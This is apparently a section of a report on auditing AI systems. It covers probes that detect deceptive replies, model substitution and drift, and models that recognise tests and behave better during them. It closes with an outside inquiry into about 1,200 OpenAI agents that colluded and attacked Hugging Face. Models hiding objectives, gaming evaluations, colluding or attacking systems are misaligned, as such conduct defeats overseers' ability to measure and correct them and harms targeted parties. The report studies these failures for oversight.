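The fairness gap is the demographic parity gap. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The reason is that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. An auditor could even skip the neural network and subtract one group's share of positive answers from the other's. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups, and about half the answers positive, the margin of error is

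1.96 × √( 0.25/50 + 0.25/50 ) ≈ 0.20

With 10,000 queries it falls to 0.02, without any view of the hidden layers.

The 1,650 classifiers were trained on synthetic data to make a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. They were not language models, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about a tool that reads CVs. But the reason for the result also applies to language models, because selection rates and name-swap gaps are also averages of outputs. The largest of the 2026 name-swap tests detected gaps of about one percentage point from the models' answers alone.

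### Catching false reports and lies

In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing the most similar input on which the model reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence. A vendor of hiring software could similarly report the decision on a nearly identical candidate.

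The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With access only to outputs, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the input that produced it. On average, adding the numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05. Together, these gains bring it to only about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often be wrong.

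This result matters most when the vendor runs the test and hands over the answers, as the Energy Department's contractors do. A tester who can use the product directly can check the vendor's answers against the product's own.

For the third audit, the researchers used conversations in which some models had instructions to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, its average AUROC was 0.90. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised this to 0.98, and with that layer, 100 examples were enough to reach 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a vendor might give an auditor most of the benefit of hidden-layer access while revealing very little of the model.

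The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies where the model changed its answer under pressure, two of the probes did no better than chance. A real auditor seldom knows in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure. The paper's charts also show the best of 64 runs for each setting, as measured on the test data, which makes the audits look somewhat better than a single auditor should expect.

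### Testing a different model from the one on sale

All three audits rely on the tester knowing which model is answering, which can be hard to establish. A test through the API may miss the filters in the finished product, which was OpenAI's objection to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. Other companies also host freely available models such as Llama, or resell access to closed ones, and they can save money by quietly using a compressed or cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study by Irena Gao and two colleagues, in which a third of the audited Llama services deviated from the original model.

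A reseller may also swap the model on only some requests, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If it does so on 10% of requests, a tester who sends 20 prompts has a 12% chance of never reaching the substitute (0.9²⁰). Swapping that few requests can still double the rate of harmful answers. If the advertised model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests and the substitute to 11%, users will get harmful answers to 2% of such requests overall.

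### Drift

A result can also go out of date while the product's name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before the update could not tell whether their findings still applied.

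Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance that a service had changed at least once within a year would be

1 − e^(−0.86) ≈ 58%

The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had 2.2 changes per service per year, while OpenAI's 19 services had none. The researchers watched OpenAI's services for a combined 6.9 years, so by the 3/n rule OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per service per year, or about one every 2.3 years.

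These figures include changes to hardware and software as well as to the models, and many of these changes may not affect fairness or safety. The researchers also set a high threshold, so they probably missed some small changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

To help customers notice changes, one of OpenAI's interfaces attaches to each reply a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names, always sending the same request. They saw between 37 and 223 different codes per name, including for the dated versions, which customers generally treat as fixed.

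A new code doesn't prove that the model's answers have changed, since OpenAI may only have moved the request to different hardware. No changes were detected in OpenAI's services in 2025, which suggests that many such moves make little difference. But because the code changes so often, a tester can't use it to show that today's product is the one somebody tested last month. OpenAI now calls the code deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

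### When the vendor or the model recognises a test

A vendor that recognises a tester's account or prompts could send the tester's requests to a more careful version of its product. This would be easy to hide, so nobody can reliably estimate how often it happens. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest making tests look like ordinary traffic by varying accounts, locations and patterns of use.

The model may also detect the test without any help from the vendor. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which models from several leading developers could tell a test from real use. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring study, the detection rate was 89% when the four CVs were identical but only 2% when the qualifications varied.

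Recognition doesn't always change behaviour, but the effect could be large if it did. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the test prompts and behaves perfectly on all of them. Then

measured rate = (1 − r) × true rate

If *r* is 89%, a true harmful response rate of 4% would be measured as 0.44%. Sending more prompts of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

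### What the remedies cost

One free precaution is to request a dated version of a model and report its full name. Only the version name stays fixed, however, and the vendor can still change the system around the model.

Repeated checks can also be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, which is a word or part of a word. Some services also return the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. The researchers take the logarithms of these probabilities and average them for each token over two batches of requests, one earlier and one later. The difference between the batches is

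S = average over all tokens of | earlier average − later average |

To find out whether *S* could be due to chance, they shuffle the requests into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least *S*. If this happens in fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles, the service has probably changed.

At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour this way costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which the model is nearly undecided, because even a tiny change to the model can shift its answers to them. This method costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and has been tried on 131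 services.

These checks are best used to detect when a model has changed, so that a tester repeats an expensive fairness test only then. None of them can show whether the model has become more biased or less safe.

A tester can check a reseller by comparing its answers with those from a trusted source. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, does this prompt by prompt and combines the results into a single p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if both services run the same model. The method can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. *One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Each model picks certain numbers more often than others, for instance, so asking the same question many times and collecting the one-word answers can help identify it.

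A mismatch doesn't prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own default instructions and randomness settings, often without documenting them. These comparisons also need a trusted source. For a closed model, that source is normally the vendor's own service, so the comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest vendor.

Protected hardware would give stronger evidence. The vendor runs the model in a sealed part of a processor, which signs each answer and certifies the model and settings that produced it. Changing either changes the certificate, and the tester never sees the weights. But the vendor has to cooperate and set the system up honestly. Ristea and Mavroudis say commercial AI services would need new hardware support, a lot of engineering and a system for managing cryptographic keys. According to Seth and Sankarapu, auditors can already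 examine models of 7 to 70 billion parameters this way, but the method requires too much extra computation for models above about 400 billion.

Legal protection costs much less, but a company or legislature has to grant it. MLCommons found that some companies prohibit benchmarking, and a researcher who opens several accounts to avoid recognition may be breaking the vendor's terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith researchers who follow established practices, drafted so that someone remains liable when a test causes harm. Who benefits would depend largely on who decides which practices count as established, since strict rules could exclude journalists and small campaign groups.

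### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours as a small part of a broader plan, in which independent auditors would use confidential information to check the leading developers' safety and security claims, much as financial auditors check company accounts. The auditors would assess the whole company as well as its models, and the risks they consider would include the facilitation of self-harm and unintended behaviour, such as giving false medical information.

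Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it for all developers of advanced models. It recommends that the leading companies reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

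The results on false reports help explain why the higher levels require deep access. An auditor who sees only the outputs a company chooses to report may be unable to tell honest ones from false ones. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, which would deal with drift better than a yearly certificate.

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, so a vendor that advertised "audited at level 2" would not be telling buyers how often its product fails. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could gain from more auditing. But the paper proposes safeguards against conflicts of interest, including mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry.

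### What tests of behaviour cannot show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, however good, cannot verify some safety claims. Their main examples are claims that a model has no hidden objective and that it does not deceive. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the argument precise:

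odds of a hidden objective after the test = odds before × P(clean test | hidden objective) / P(clean test | none)

If a model with a hidden objective always behaves well when tested, it is as certain to give clean answers as a model without one, so even a million clean answers would not change the odds that a model has a hidden objective. If it revealed the objective in 1% of answers, 300 clean answers would cut those odds to about a twentieth of their starting value (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Clean answers are therefore weakest as evidence when a model with a hidden objective would reliably recognise tests, and stronger when it would sometimes reveal the objective.

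They accept that behavioural tests are enough for setting limits on bias and for showing that a model can do something. Most of the marketing claims in the earlier cases concern what a product writes or decides, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. It does apply to promises that an assistant has no hidden agenda or will never deceive its users. It also applies to the part of the federal neutrality order about judgements that developers "intentionally encode", if a developer has trained a model to conceal them.

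X0PA AI's phrase "explainable, bias-free AI" contains two claims, and behavioural tests can only partly check the first. Testers can measure bias by swapping candidates' names. But if "explainable" means that the software's stated reasons are its real ones, it is a claim about the model's internals. Plausible explanations can't prove it, however many there are, but a behavioural test can disprove it. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its explanations never mentioned either.

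If a model can detect when it is being tested for bias and shows less bias during the test, a claim about its bias becomes as hard to verify as one about its hidden motives.

Seth and Sankarapu don't think looking inside models is a ready solution either. They propose a pilot in which an independent verifier would reproduce three kinds of internal evidence. One kind would come from a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples not used to train it. The results on unfamiliar lies suggest that meeting this threshold will mean little unless those examples include new kinds of deception.

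Even a very good probe would raise many false alarms if deception is rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught at least 95% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, such a probe would catch 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged replies would be deceptive.

Brundage and colleagues, like Seth and Sankarapu, want auditors to see model internals. But the highest level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme is about deception by the company, while Seth and Sankarapu worry about deception by the model. An honest company could open all its records to an auditor and still not know whether its model had a hidden objective.

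### Six days inside OpenAI

An outside inquiry in summer 2026 had far more access than most testers get, but its terms still limited what it could find. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three researchers work at its offices for six days over three visits. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and the findings.

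The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, and how the agents reasoned and worked together. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The inquiry therefore could not directly assess the safeguards behind OpenAI's assurance that it tests experimental models under strict control, which California's lawsuit disputes. The findings are still relevant to that assurance, because about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate.

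The researchers couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't run a paired-prompt test, which finds a cause by rerunning the situation with one detail changed.

The choice of records also mattered. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked but not what share of the agents joined in, because agents that took no part are less likely to be in it. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They revised their report substantially and estimated that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had taken part. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, its account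 would have been much less complete.

The researchers also needed computing power. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person 65,000 hours. The researchers used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says the reading agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it can't rule out that they presented a misleading picture.

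OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

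Companies and evaluators are still negotiating these terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI backed "editorial independence". A letter supported by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set conditions for evaluators working inside the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). One measure under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators work.
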